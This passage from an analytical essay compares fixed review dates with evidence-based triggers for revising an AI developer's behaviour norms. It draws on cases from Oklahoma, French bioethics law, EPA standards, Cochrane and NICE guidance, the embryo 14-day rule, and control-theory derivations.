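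In August 2026 Governor Kevin Stitt called the vote himself, for April 6, 2027. He argued that the duty takes effect without any action by the legislature. The state's attorney general replied that only the legislature can start the process, by passing a measure for the governor to sign. *Former state lawmaker sues Stitt over call for Oklahoma constitutional convention* (Ramos, 2026) reported that a former legislator sued in September to stop the vote. The case was still pending on November 21, according to the anonymous newsletter *Oklahoma Civics Class* (GenXpletives, 2026).

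The legislature had considered its own version that spring. The House passed a resolution that would have made sitting legislators all 149 of the convention's delegates, but the Senate let it die. If the Senate had passed it too, Oklahoma would have met its duty to ask, but legislators would have run a convention that might reduce their own power.

Anyone could see that the 1990 deadline had been missed, but 36 years passed before an official with any claim to authority called a vote. Courts might have acted sooner, but Snider observes that courts in other states have often treated such disputes as political questions, which are for politicians to resolve.

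### France's bioethics laws

France's bioethics laws govern matters such as organ donation, embryo research and fertility treatment. Each of the main laws contains a clause that requires Parliament to examine it again within a set number of years. These clauses resemble a norm review more closely than the American votes do, because they oblige a body to reconsider a particular set of rules. Parliament has nevertheless finished late every time:

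| Law | Promised re-examination | Next government bill | Next law | Actual interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1994 | within 5 years | June 2001 | August 2004 | 10 years |
| August 2004 | within 5 years | October 2010 | July 2011 | 7 years |
| July 2011 | within 7 years | July 2019 | August 2021 | 10 years |
| August 2021 | within 7 years | – | – | – |

The clauses leave some room for argument about what counts as late, because an examination can begin before there is a bill. Preparations for the 2021 law began on time, with a public consultation in early 2018. But each government presented its bill after the deadline. In two of the three cases, the French Parliament then took two years or more to pass the bill, and nobody can go to court to make it legislate.

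The deadlines did give the public a regular chance to take part. Since 2011, French law has required the National Consultative Ethics Committee to organize a public debate before any major bioethics reform. In 2018 the committee held hearings and regional meetings, convened a panel of 22 citizens and collected about 65,000 contributions online. Opponents of wider access to fertility treatment took part in large numbers. The committee warned that the contributors were not a representative sample, and it then recommended wider access despite the opposition.

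The 2021 law opened fertility treatment to single women and female couples. It also allowed adults conceived with donated sperm or eggs to learn the donor's identity. Parliament kept the bans on surrogacy and on treatment with a dead partner's sperm. President Macron had already supported wider access to treatment during his election campaign, so that change might have come without a scheduled review. But the schedule ensured that Parliament considered less popular subjects at the same time.

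The fixed dates also did not stop Parliament from acting early. In 2013, two years into a seven-year interval, it replaced the general ban on embryo research with a system of permits. A developer with fixed review dates could likewise revise a norm between reviews whenever it had reason to.

### Air quality and small businesses

The Clean Air Act gives outsiders a way to enforce a review date. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must complete a review of each national air quality standard every five years and revise the standard if appropriate. If it misses the deadline, any citizen can sue. The agency has still been late more often than not, as its decisions on three pollutants show:

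| Pollutant | Years of completed decisions | Years between decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1979, 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015, 2020 | 14, 4, 11, 7, 5 |
| Particles | 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020, 2024 | 10, 9, 6, 8, 4 |
| Lead | 1978, 2008, 2016 | 30, 8 |

Only three of these twelve gaps were about five years or shorter, and the median was eight years. The gaps are long partly because the EPA has to assess a large scientific literature, consult an independent committee of scientists and take public comments before it decides.

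Lawsuits ended several of the delays, and the five-year deadline often worked by giving someone grounds to ask a judge for a firmer one. The American Lung Association sued over the particle standard in the 1990s, and a court set the timetable that led to the 1997 decision. An environmental group in Missouri sued over the lead standard, and a court set a timetable for that review too. In 2008 the EPA lowered the lead limit by 90%, after leaving it unchanged for three decades. A court order also set the date of the 2015 ozone decision.

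A judge can order the EPA to decide but can't choose the outcome. In 2020 the EPA left its ozone and particle standards unchanged. It published its reasons, so critics could dispute them. In 2024, under a new administration, it tightened the particle standard.

The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 sets a much weaker schedule. Section 610 requires federal agencies to review rules with "a significant economic impact upon a substantial number of small entities", such as small businesses and local governments, within ten years, with extensions of up to five more. The Act defines neither "significant" nor "substantial", so each agency largely decides which of its rules the schedule covers. In 1999 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that agencies interpreted the duty in different ways. Their discretion also makes compliance rates hard to interpret,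 since an agency that lists few rules for review will miss few reviews.

In 2007 the same auditors reported that compulsory reviews most often led to no change, while voluntary reviews led to changes more often. This is some evidence against fixed schedules, but agencies naturally choose to review rules they already suspect are faulty. Compulsory reviews also cover rules that nobody in the agency doubts, including some that outsiders object to.

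Since 1996, small businesses harmed by a rule have been able to sue over a missed section 610 review. A firm has less reason to sue than the Lung Association had, because it would pay for the whole lawsuit and the review might not change the rule.

In January 2021, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a harsher remedy, a policy under which most of its regulations would expire if it failed to review them in time. It withdrew the policy in 2022, before any had expired. Expiry gives officials a strong reason to hold reviews, but if they don't, the consequences fall on other people. In the invented case, the consent requirement could lapse because a committee had been too busy to meet, even though no one had decided to drop it.

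### Which conditions can a developer meet?

States kept their dates most reliably when the duty was small and clearly assigned to someone. A secretary of state can put a fixed question on a ballot quickly, without any agreement about the answer. The French Parliament and the EPA had to complete long, contested work, and both usually finished late. A date for opening a review is therefore easier to keep than a date for finishing one, although a review that opens on time can still take years.

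A private AI developer can meet these conditions more easily than a parliament can. It can publish a list of the norms on the schedule and name the employee who must open each review, which would avoid the vagueness of section 610. A committee that reviews one norm, such as the consent requirement, has far less to read than the EPA does. The developer could also publish its reasons for keeping a norm, as the EPA did in 2020.

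Enforcement is harder. A developer that breaks a promise to review its norms faces criticism and, if customers relied on the promise, perhaps a complaint to a consumer protection agency. Nobody has a right to sue like the one in the Clean Air Act. California's SB 53 requires a yearly review, but only of risk frameworks. For most behavior norms, a review date would hold only if the developer were willing to keep it, and the argument for dates began from the worry that those in power may be unwilling.

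A developer can also change the schedule. When Oklahoma's legislators wanted to end their 20-year duty, they had to ask the voters, who refused. Anthropic needed no outside permission when it doubled the interval between its capability tests. It may have had good reasons, but a developer could do the same a week before a review was due, just to avoid it. To prevent that, a developer would have to give someone else a say over schedule changes, for example through a contract or an independent board.

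## What does waiting for evidence secure, and where has it failed?

A developer with 200 norms and a yearly schedule has to review all 200 every year, even if only five have become doubtful. Under a trigger rule, it would review only the norms for which it had some evidence of a problem. Medicine offers the best test of this idea because publishers of medical guidance have tried both rules and measured the results, although medical questions are mostly about facts rather than values.

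### The argument for triggers

The main attraction of triggers is that reviewers can spend their time on norms where something has changed. A committee can interview the people each norm affects if it reopens five norms a year, but it can do little more than read the norms if it reopens 200. Finding those five, however, takes staff who follow the polls, petitions and published arguments on all 200. These staff will probably overlook any kind of change they did not expect. A trigger rule saves effort only if this monitoring takes less work than the reviews it replaces.

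Triggers also allow urgent cases to be reviewed before the next scheduled date. If criminals began in February to defraud widows with AI imitations of their dead husbands, a developer that reviews its norms every January would not have to reconsider its rules on imitation for eleven months. It could choose to reconsider them sooner, as the French Parliament did when it changed its embryo research rules ahead of schedule, so a trigger matters most for a developer that would rather not act. However, urgency is a poor guide to importance. A slow change in how people mourn can matter as much as a fraud that makes headlines, even though it never becomes urgent on any particular day.

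A trigger rule leaves norms as they are unless someone has reason to doubt them, so people can rely on them. Guideline makers value stability because doctors struggle to follow recommendations that keep changing. But stability is a reason to limit revisions, and a review can leave a norm unchanged.

A more serious objection is that a trigger rule treats silence as consent. A norm may go unchallenged because everyone accepts it, or because the people it harms are few, don't know it exists or can't produce the required evidence. In the invented case of imitating the dead, a grieving son sees only that the assistant refused his request. He may never learn that it was following a written norm, let alone that enough complaints could trigger a review of that norm.

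### How fast medical guidance goes out of date

Doctors base many decisions on systematic reviews, which collect and combine the trials on one question. Deciding whether a systematic review needs an update corresponds to reviewing a norm.

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) examined whether 100 systematic reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, published between 1995 and 2005, had been followed by evidence important enough to justify an update. New trials counted if adding them made the result for a main outcome or for deaths gain or lose statistical significance, or changed the size of the effect by at least half. Findings that would affect doctors' decisions, such as a previously unknown harm, also counted.

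Such signals appeared for 57 of the 100 systematic reviews, after a median of 5.5 years. Within two years, 23% had a signal, and 7% were already out of date on the day of publication. A five-year schedule would have suited the typical systematic review but would have left nearly a quarter outdated for three years or more. A two-year schedule would have been too early for about three quarters. Systematic reviews on heart disease went out of date faster than others, but no feature of the original publication reliably predicted which would need an update within two years. This is good evidence for triggers, because a publisher cannot set the right dates in advance without knowing which guidance will age quickly. The exact percentages are less certain, since the researchers judged the need for updates without consulting specialists in each subject.

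Individual recommendations in clinical guidelines seem to last somewhat longer. Researchers searched for later studies that might change 113 recommendations from four Spanish national guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity. They found that 92% were still valid after one year, 81% after three years and 78% after four.

In the Spanish project, watching for new evidence took 43 people about 1,170 hours. They retrieved more than 39,000 references, and of the 668 that were relevant to the 113 recommendations, only 69 could have justified an update. The clinical experts and the methodologist who assessed these references agreed only slightly better than chance on which ones mattered. Narrower searches take much less work. In the cohort of 100 systematic reviews, a combination of two search methods found most of the important new trials, and a reader had to check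 a median of only 71 new records for each systematic review.

### Why Cochrane gave up its two-year rule

Cochrane, an international organization that publishes systematic reviews, gave up a simple evidence trigger for updating them, and later gave up a fixed schedule too. Garner, Hopewell and colleagues (2016) report in *When and how to update systematic reviews* that Cochrane first aimed to update each review when new evidence became available, then every two years, and finally according to need and priority.

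The two-year rule failed mainly because Cochrane lacked the capacity to follow it. Cochrane had 5,418 systematic reviews in February 2013, according to *A multicomponent decision tool for prioritising the updating of systematic reviews* (Takwoingi, Hopewell and colleagues, 2013), and would have had to update about 2,700 a year while also writing new ones. It updated only about 20% of its reviews every two years. More staff would not have solved the whole problem, because updating too early can introduce bias as well as waste effort. A developer with 200 norms would have far fewer to review, so this failure is weaker evidence against fixed dates for AI than for medicine.

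Takwoingi and colleagues proposed replacing the rule with something close to a numerical trigger. Their tool estimates the probability that new trials will change a conclusion, using the number of new trials and their statistical weight relative to the old ones. They suggest a threshold of around 50%. Cochrane's airway diseases group tried an early version on 21 of its most popular systematic reviews and, in five days, identified eight that needed updating.

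Garner and colleagues drew on a panel of authors, editors, statisticians and guideline developers, who preferred judgment to a single number. Their checklist has three steps:

1. Decide whether the question still matters to patients or policymakers, and whether the original work used sound methods.
2. Look for new studies, new methods and new information about studies already included.
3. Judge whether any of this would change the findings or their credibility enough to justify the effort.

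The panel concluded that "mechanical rules appear unworkable", and two of its examples show why it wanted judgment. In the first, a trial of two million children confirmed that mass deworming had no effect on deaths. The trial did not change the conclusion of the existing systematic review, but Cochrane updated the review because readers would have distrusted one that left out so large a trial. In the second, doctors believed that research had settled the value of steroids for women in premature labor, but a large trial in 2015 found that promoting the treatment in low- and middle-income countries increased deaths among newborns.

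Copying the first step for AI norms would be risky. Garner and colleagues suggest citations and downloads as signs that a question matters. A developer that ranked its norms by how many conversations they affect would put the consent requirement near the bottom, even though it matters a great deal to a few bereaved families and to the religious minority.

There is little sign that new evidence has made Cochrane's updates come sooner. Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018), in *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, followed 682 systematic reviews from 2010 and found that 43% had been updated by June 2017. The median wait was 25 months when a relevant new trial appeared within a year of publication, and 34 months otherwise. Only 15 reviews were in the first group, too few to tell whether the difference was real or due to chance. The eight updates that changed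 a conclusion took a median of 48 months, compared with 33 for the rest. A longer wait gives contrary evidence more time to accumulate, which may explain some of that gap.

*Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that 64% of the 8,477 systematic reviews it covered had never been updated by the end of 2024. Some were too recent to need an update, and others covered subjects on which no important new research had appeared. But Cochrane does not routinely state whether it considers the evidence conclusive, so a reader of an old review often can't tell whether somebody has checked for new research and found none or nobody has looked.

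In *Updating a review*, part of Cochrane's handbook, Cumpston and Flemyng (2024) offer a partial remedy. They tell authors who search for new studies and find none to publish the updated version anyway, so that readers know it is current. They also want every systematic review assessed periodically but updated only if that seems worthwhile, and they acknowledge that experts still don't agree on when to update. Since April 2025, Cochrane has guided authors who propose an update through a more detailed set of questions, without changing the underlying policy.

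### How NICE watches for evidence

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for England's health service, also began with fixed dates, but it found that reviewing every guideline after three years was inefficient. New drugs for type 2 diabetes appeared so often that the guidance needed a review after about two years, while guidelines on subjects with fewer new developments could go five years without one.

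NICE later built its review system around events. *Ensuring that published guidelines are current and accurate* lists several that could affect a guideline, such as an important new study, a change in the law or the withdrawal of a drug. Staff sort these events and deal with safety issues first. With more than 350 guidelines to look after, NICE does not normally consult outside groups on whether an event justifies an update. This saves time, but patients who think NICE has misjudged an event have no regular opportunity to object before it decides.

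Under the current rules, published in October 2025 (NICE, 2025), staff decide what to watch for each piece of guidance when they publish it. At a minimum, they consider safety warnings and any information that people send in. They may also track particular trials, or schedule a review for when research results are due. An AI developer adopting the consent requirement could likewise record that results from a large study of bereaved families are due in 2028 and commit to reading them.

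The weak point of evidence triggers is staffing. NICE promises to investigate important new information "subject to constraints on capacity", so a trigger does not guarantee a review. Monitoring can also stop altogether. NICE suspended its checks on clinical guidelines in January 2013, and its board did not agree on a process for restarting them until July, according to its *Interim clinical guideline surveillance process and methods guide 2013* (2013). If an AI developer quietly stopped monitoring for six months, outsiders would see no triggers and might conclude that nothing had changed.

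### Living guidelines

Some guideline makers now watch the evidence continuously and update one recommendation at a time, producing what they call living guidelines. NICE did this during the COVID-19 pandemic, searching for new studies every week and checking on unfinished trials every month. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, analyzed the 1,182 recommendations in NICE's 26 COVID-19 guidelines. NICE published updates an average of 29 days after a surveillance decision, much faster than Cochrane, which often takes years.

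Even so, the median recommendation lasted 739 days (about two years) before NICE updated or withdrew it. Recommendations on drugs lasted 335 days, while those on other treatments lasted 775 days. Weekly searches were therefore more useful for some parts of a guideline than for others, and McFarlane and colleagues recommend closer monitoring where change is faster.

Living guidelines are also expensive to maintain. *Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?*, an evaluation of Australia's stroke guidelines, found that developers and users considered the approach feasible and thought it increased trust, but recommended reserving it for serious conditions on which the evidence changes quickly. *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension in Pregnancy Guideline 2023* reports that the society wanted to maintain its guideline this way and expected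 parts of it to need updating within two years, but lacked the sustained funding to do so.

### Evidence about drugs and evidence about norms

Medicine has a broadly agreed measure of new evidence. If a large randomized trial finds that a drug increases deaths, even doctors who otherwise disagree will accept that the guidance needs review. No trial could show that relatives should be free to imitate the dead without consent. A poll could show that more people now think so, but reviewers would still have to decide how much weight to give it. Even with medicine's agreed measure, the Spanish experts could hardly agree on which studies mattered, and a panel judging moral arguments would probably do no better.

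In the COVID-19 guidelines, recommendations that rested on quantitative evidence had a median life of 321 days, while those that rested only on the committee's consensus had a median of 739 days. The consensus recommendations may have lasted longer because they were sounder, or because no study was ever likely to contradict them. They also covered different subjects, such as how to organize services, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right. Most behavior norms resemble the consensus recommendations. If a norm goes a long time without triggering a review, a developer should not take that as proof that the norm is right.

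The practical lessons carry over better because they don't depend on whether the evidence is a drug trial or an opinion poll. Monitoring evidence takes staff and money, nobody can reliably predict which guidance will become outdated soonest, and readers can interpret a lack of updates only if the people monitoring the evidence publish what they checked.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The best-known recent test of an evidence trigger on a moral norm comes from embryology. In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilization. Around then, the embryo forms the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the start of the body's layout, and can no longer split into twins. Britain made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it in laws or guidelines.

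For decades the limit did not constrain researchers, because no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for much longer than a week. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and ended the experiments to avoid breaking the rule. Scientists and ethicists immediately began calling for the rule to be reconsidered. A laboratory advance had triggered these calls, not a change in public opinion or a newly discovered flaw in Warnock's reasoning. The advance showed only that the rule had begun to prevent work that researchers could otherwise do.

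Few scientists had objected to the limit earlier because none of them could reach it, so their silence was not evidence that they agreed with it. The same could happen with AI norms. The consent requirement would affect hardly any families until voice models could work from a short recording. A new capability is therefore a useful trigger for review, and a developer can recognize it more easily than a change in values. But it shows only that a norm now matters in practice, and the reviewers still have to work out whether the norm is right.

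The reconsideration was slow. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many scientists follow, kept the 14-day limit in its 2016 edition. In 2021 it removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research, without setting a new limit. It called for public discussion in each country and said specialist committees could consider individual projects where the public broadly supported such research and the law allowed it. Critics objected that the society had dropped a clear boundary before that discussion took place.

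The society's guidelines could not change British law. Britain held a dialogue with about 70 members of the public in 2023, and in November 2024 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates the field, backed an extension to 28 days. Only Parliament can make that change, and a year later the government had not introduced a bill. The trigger had opened the question within days, but more than nine years later Britain had not made a decision. An AI developer could act much faster, but it could also change a norm before the public had discussed it.

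### A petition without a deadline

A trigger can also be met and then ignored. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in its judgment, contributes to pollution likely to endanger public health or welfare. Unlike the five-year reviews under the same Act, this duty has no fixed date. It begins when the EPA judges that there is a danger, so the EPA itself decides whether the trigger has been met.

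In October 1999 the International Center for Technology Assessment, a small campaign group, and 18 other organizations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. They had a strong case. The agency's own general counsel had concluded the year before that it had the power to regulate carbon dioxide, and scientific evidence of warming was accumulating. The answer took years:

| Date | Event | Time since the petition |
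|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | The EPA asks for public comments | 1 year 3 months |
| September 2003 | The EPA refuses the petition | 3 years 11 months |
| April 2007 | The Supreme Court rejects the EPA's reasons | 7 years 5 months |
| December 2009 | The EPA finds that greenhouse gases endanger the public | 10 years 2 months |

The EPA argued in its refusal that the Act gave it no power over greenhouse gases, and that using such a power would be unwise even if it had one. It cited scientific uncertainty and the president's preference for other policies. It never judged whether the gases were harmful, and so avoided the duty to regulate them that would have followed from finding that they were.

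Massachusetts and other states, cities and organizations challenged the refusal. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. The agency could decline to act only if it determined that the gases do not contribute to climate change, or if it gave a reasonable explanation, based on the Act rather than on general policy preferences, of why it could not or would not decide whether they do. The Court did not order the EPA to find that the gases were a danger, and it set no deadline for a new decision. The EPA made the finding 32 months later, under a new president, and moved to withdraw it in 2025, under another.

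A trigger therefore needs a deadline for deciding whether it has been met. American law required the EPA only to respond to the petition within a reasonable time, and petitioners who objected to a delay had to persuade a judge that it was unreasonable. An AI developer could promise to declare within 30 days whether a trigger has been met and to publish its reasons. If it missed the deadline, the review would open automatically, so staff could not block a review by leaving a petition unanswered. Deciding whether to open a review need not take more than 30 days, even though a careful review may take much longer. NICE's COVID-19 team published whole updates in about that time, although it already had its experts and methods in place.

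Critics of an AI norm usually could not sue as Massachusetts did, but they could at least point to a date, and the developer could no longer describe years of silence as careful consideration.

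## For the same number of reviews, which rule keeps a norm closer to public values?

The EPA, Cochrane and the French Parliament differ in staff, powers and subject matter, so we can't tell from their records how much a different timing rule alone would have helped any of them. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system close to a target, allows a cleaner comparison. Engineers have long compared correcting a machine at regular intervals with correcting it only when it has strayed too far, holding the average number of corrections equal. In the simplest case, triggers do better by a factor of three. The derivation uses only averages and squares, and each of its assumptions can fail for behavior norms.

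### One norm and a wandering public

Suppose that at each review of the norm on imitating the dead, the committee matches the norm exactly to current public support. Support was 62% at the last review. The gap is the number of points support has moved since, up or down. Squaring the gap gives large gaps more weight, so a gap of 8 points counts four times as much as one of 4.

Suppose also that support moves at random, rising or falling by a small step *e* in each short period with equal chances, whatever it did before. A gap of *x* becomes either *x + e* or *x − e*, so its square becomes *x² + 2xe + e²* or *x² − 2xe + e²*, which average *x² + e²*. The mean squared gap therefore grows by *e²* at every step, however large the gap is. If *s²* is its growth over a year, then *s* is the typical size of a year's movement.

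Under a calendar rule with a review every *T* years, the mean squared gap climbs in a straight line from zero just after one review to *s²T* just before the next. Its average is half the final value:

*mean squared gap with fixed dates = s²T/2*

Under a trigger rule, a review opens as soon as the gap reaches a threshold of *d* points in either direction. The squared gap grows by *s²* a year on average and equals *d²* when the review opens, so the average time between reviews is *d²/s²* years.

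The mean squared gap under a trigger rule takes one more step, using fourth powers. The average of *(x + e)⁴* and *(x − e)⁴* is *x⁴ + 6x²e² + e⁴*, and the last term is negligible when the steps are small. So *x⁴* grows, on average, at a yearly rate of *6s²* times the squared gap. Between two reviews it grows from zero to *d⁴*, which means that the squared gap, added up over the whole interval, averages *d⁴/(6s²)*. Dividing by the average length of the interval, *d²/s²*, gives:

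*mean squared gap with a trigger = d²/6*

The two rules produce the same number of reviews when *d² = s²T*. The trigger rule then has a mean squared gap of *s²T/6*, one third of that under fixed dates.

Åström and Bernhardsson (1999) derived this result in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* for a machine that a controller resets to its target. When they compared the trigger with a more conventional controller, which applies a steady correction between measurements at fixed times, the ratio rose to 4.7. They attributed most of that improvement to the timing. Goldenshluger and Mirkin (2017) later proved in *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* that no other trigger does better in this one-dimensional case at the same average rate.

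With invented figures of *s* = 4 points and *T* = 4 years, the matching threshold is 8 points. A review would open when support fell to 54% or rose to 70%.

| | Review every 4 years | Review at an 8-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between reviews | 4 years | 4 years |
| Mean squared gap | 32 | 10.7 |
| Root-mean-square gap | 5.7 points | 3.3 points |
| Gap when a review opens | over 8 points about a third of the time | 8 points |

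The committee would have to meet every 16 months to get down to 3.3 points with fixed dates. Fixed dates do worse because the committee sometimes meets when little has changed, while at other times a large gap lasts for years. In this model, support is within a point of its previous level at about one scheduled review in ten. The trigger rule moves reviews from periods when support changes little to periods when it changes more, but the developer has to accept irregular timing. About one wait in eleven would be shorter than a year, and about one in seventeen would be longer than ten years.

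The 3.3-point figure also holds only if someone knows the gap at every moment. Åström and Bernhardsson give an approximate formula for a threshold checked only at intervals. With a threshold of 8 points, monthly polls would raise the root-mean-square gap to about 3.4 points and yearly polls to about 4.6, even if the polls had no error. Yearly polls would therefore remove much of the threshold's advantage over a review every four years, but not all of it.

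### A predictable drift

Now suppose that support falls by exactly 2 points a year instead of wandering, and that everyone knows it. The gap then grows to 8 points in the four years after each review, so a four-year schedule and an 8-point threshold produce reviews on the same days. The root-mean-square gap is 4.6 points under both rules. The trigger rule's whole advantage in the first model therefore came from unpredictable changes in support.

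If the trend in public views is known, a third policy is to set the norm ahead of current views. *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2010) studies a firm that has to decide when to check and change its price. Under steady inflation, the firm does best to set each new price too high at first, by about half the rise it expects before the next change. A committee that aimed ahead in the same way would halve its root-mean-square gap to 2.3 points. But its new norm would fit the views it expected the public to hold two years later, which might be hard to defend to people who hold the current view.

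Real opinion probably combines trends, random movement and sudden jumps. Jumps favor triggers even more than random movement does. If support stayed still for years and then moved 10 points in a week, a trigger rule would open a review that week, while under a calendar rule with four-year intervals the wait would average two years. Triggers also do better when a gap tends to widen once it opens, for example because an unpopular norm provokes a campaign that makes it more unpopular. Åström and Bernhardsson found that the advantage of triggers was larger in systems that tend to move further and further from their target, especially when corrections were far apart.

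### When finding out is expensive

So far, reviews have taken effort but information about the gap has been free. Alvarez and colleagues describe a firm that pays one fixed cost to find out the best price and another to change its own price. The best price wanders at random, and the firm loses money in proportion to the squared gap between the two prices. For a norm, finding out could mean a survey or a public consultation, and changing could mean rewriting the text and retraining the model.

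We can work out the two extreme cases from the formulas for the mean squared gap alone. We measure every cost in the same unit as the squared gap, so a cost of 1 is as bad as a one-point gap that lasts a year.

- If only finding out is costly, at a price of *a* each time, the developer should do it at fixed intervals. The yearly total is *a/T + s²T/2*, which is lowest when *T = √(2a)/s*. Making information four times as expensive doubles the interval.
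- If only changing is costly, at a price of *b* each time, the developer should watch continuously and act at a threshold. The yearly total is *bs²/d² + d²/6*, which is lowest when *d⁴ = 6bs²*. The cost of a change has to rise sixteenfold to double the threshold.

These results match the solutions of Alvarez and colleagues for small costs and no inflation. A fixed schedule is the best policy when the main expense is learning what people think, because the developer has no new evidence to react to between inquiries.

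When both costs matter, the best policy sets a date for checking the price and a threshold for changing it. The firm changes its price only if it finds a gap above the threshold, then waits the longest interval before checking again. If it finds a smaller gap, it leaves the price alone and shortens the wait by *(gap/s)²*. Suppose the longest wait is two years, the threshold is 5 points and *s* is still 4. The firm would check again in 21 months after finding a gap of 2 points, but in a year after finding a gap of 4 points, because the price might soon need changing.

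Surveys of firms fit this mixed policy fairly well. The median firm in the euro area reviewed its price 2.7 times a year and changed it once. The median British firm reviewed its price four times a year and changed it twice. In France, 57% of firms changed their prices less often than they reviewed them, and only 5% changed them more often. Alvarez and colleagues caution that the surveys measured these frequencies imprecisely, but reviews outnumbered changes in nearly every industry.

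For behavior norms, the better rule depends on what the developer needs to know. One question in a regular opinion survey costs far less than a committee's review, so a developer can afford to trigger reviews when the answers cross a threshold. It costs much more to learn what people think of imitating the dead after they have heard from bereaved families and the religious minority. A developer could not hold that kind of consultation every month to check whether the gap had reached 8 points, so it would have to use fixed dates.

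### An opponent who knows the threshold

Random movements don't react to the rule, but a company, a government or a campaign group that wants to keep a norm might. Engineers study such problems by looking for the worst possible disturbance instead of averaging over random ones. They measure performance by the gain, the largest ratio of a system's total response to the total disturbance, both calculated from squares. If the gain is low, even a clever opponent can't use a small disturbance to cause a large deviation.

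Antunes and Hespanha (2023), in *Event-triggered control cannot improve the ℓ2 gain of h∞ optimal periodic control*, proved a limit on triggers by this measure. In their setting, a scheduler watches a linear system at discrete steps and decides when to send its state to a controller. They compared every possible pair of scheduler and controller with the best controller that receives the state at fixed intervals of *h* steps. For any such pair there is a disturbance that produces at least one of two results:

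- The gain is at least as large as with fixed intervals.
- The scheduler sends the state at least as often, on average, as once every *h* steps.

So no trigger can guarantee both a lower gain and fewer transmissions against every disturbance. The proof needs some technical conditions, which Antunes and Hespanha consider mild. One is that the scheduler never waits longer than some maximum, however long that is.

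They proved the theorem by constructing the disturbance. The opponent knows the trigger and simulates what it will do next. If the scheduler is about to transmit soon, the opponent applies the standard worst-case disturbance, which keeps transmissions frequent. If not, the opponent adds as much extra disturbance as possible without setting off the trigger. In one example, transmitting at every step kept the squared response to at most twice the squared disturbance. With a threshold scheduler that could skip every other step, the opponent raised that ratio to 2.27.

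The theorem does not prove that fixed intervals are better. Antunes and Hespanha note that triggers can still improve on them for particular disturbances that occur in practice, and that triggers keep their advantage when performance is averaged over random disturbances. The theorem also assumes a linear system with a known controller, which does not describe public opinion. But the opponent's two tactics have plausible counterparts in public life. A group that wanted the norm reopened could try to produce one 8-point swing after another. A group that benefited from an outdated norm could campaign just hard enough to hold the shift at 7 points, so that no review would open. Under a calendar rule, the committee would find that 7-point gap within four years.

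### Many norms at once

A trigger can lose nearly all its advantage over fixed dates if the developer reviews a model specification's many norms together. In *Performance implications of different p-norms in level-triggered sampling*, Meister and Allgöwer (2023) analyzed several quantities that wander independently and at the same rate, with a controller that resets all of them at once. The best trigger acts when the sum of the squared gaps reaches a threshold. With *n* quantities, its mean squared gap is *n/(n + 2)* times that of fixed dates at the same average frequency. The ratio is a third for one norm, half for two and 83% for ten. For the developer with 200 norms, it would be 99%.

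This is because independent movements average out. Support for any one norm is unpredictable, but the total movement across 200 norms grows at a nearly steady rate, so a trigger based on that total opens reviews at almost regular intervals. The trigger loses less of its advantage if a few norms account for most of the movement. Thelander Andrén, Bernhardsson and colleagues proved in *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (2017) that with unequal movements, the figure for fixed dates is between *1 + 2/n* and 3 times the figure for the best trigger, approaching 3 when nearly all the movement is in one quantity.

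A worse design reopens every norm as soon as any one of them reaches its threshold. Meister and Allgöwer proved that fixed dates beat this trigger once there are enough quantities, which in their simulations meant around 40. The committee would often reconsider the other norms just because one had moved. A developer can avoid this problem by giving each norm its own threshold and reopening only the norm that reaches it. Each norm is then a separate one-dimensional problem, and the trigger regains its threefold advantage.

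Separate triggers are less helpful when the parts have to stay in agreement. In *Analysis of Time- versus Event-Triggered Consensus for a Single-Integrator Multi-Agent System*, Meister, Aurzada and colleagues (2022) studied identical agents, such as robots, that try to hold a common position by exchanging messages. They proved that beyond a certain number of agents, at the same average message rate, triggered messages keep the group less closely together than messages sent at fixed times. Meister and Allgöwer later found the same result among quantities that did not need to agree, and so traced the problem to the form of the trigger.

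Agents' heavy use of a shared network can also make triggered messages perform worse than scheduled ones, as Meister, Dürr and Allgöwer (2022) found in *Shared Network Effects in Time- versus Event-Triggered Consensus*. The backlog in Beltoft and colleagues' simulated committee is a loose parallel, since a network may lose a message, whereas a committee usually only postpones a case.

### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

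One recent proposal applies a similar calculation directly to AI and public values. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a way to update a system's behavior as people's preferences change, without repeating the expensive parts of training. It has three stages:

1. Many people compare pairs of answers. From their choices, engineers learn a small set of basic preference functions and, for each person, a list of weights on those functions. The weights amount to a compact model of what that person prefers.
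2. When the AI has to respond, it drafts several candidate answers. A jury of these personal models ranks the candidates, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. Later, new people answer a small selection of the original questions. Engineers leave the basic functions as they are and fit only the new people's weights, which takes far less data and computing power than starting again.

Freedman keeps the jury current with a sliding window. At each time step, *N* new people join, and the jury consists of everyone recruited in the last *w* steps. The jury's error is the distance between its preferences and those of the whole population today, roughly the average amount by which individual preferences would have to shift to turn one group into the other. Freedman proves that this error is at most the sum of three terms:

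*error ≤ estimation + sampling + (w − 1)δ/2*

The estimation term covers errors in fitting each juror's weights from a limited number of answers. The sampling term arises because a finite jury never matches the population exactly. The last term measures staleness. If the population's preferences move by at most *δ* in a step, jurors recruited *j* steps ago are out of date by at most *jδ*. The window contains equal numbers of jurors recruited at each step from 0 to *w − 1* steps ago, so on average they were recruited *(w − 1)/2* steps ago.

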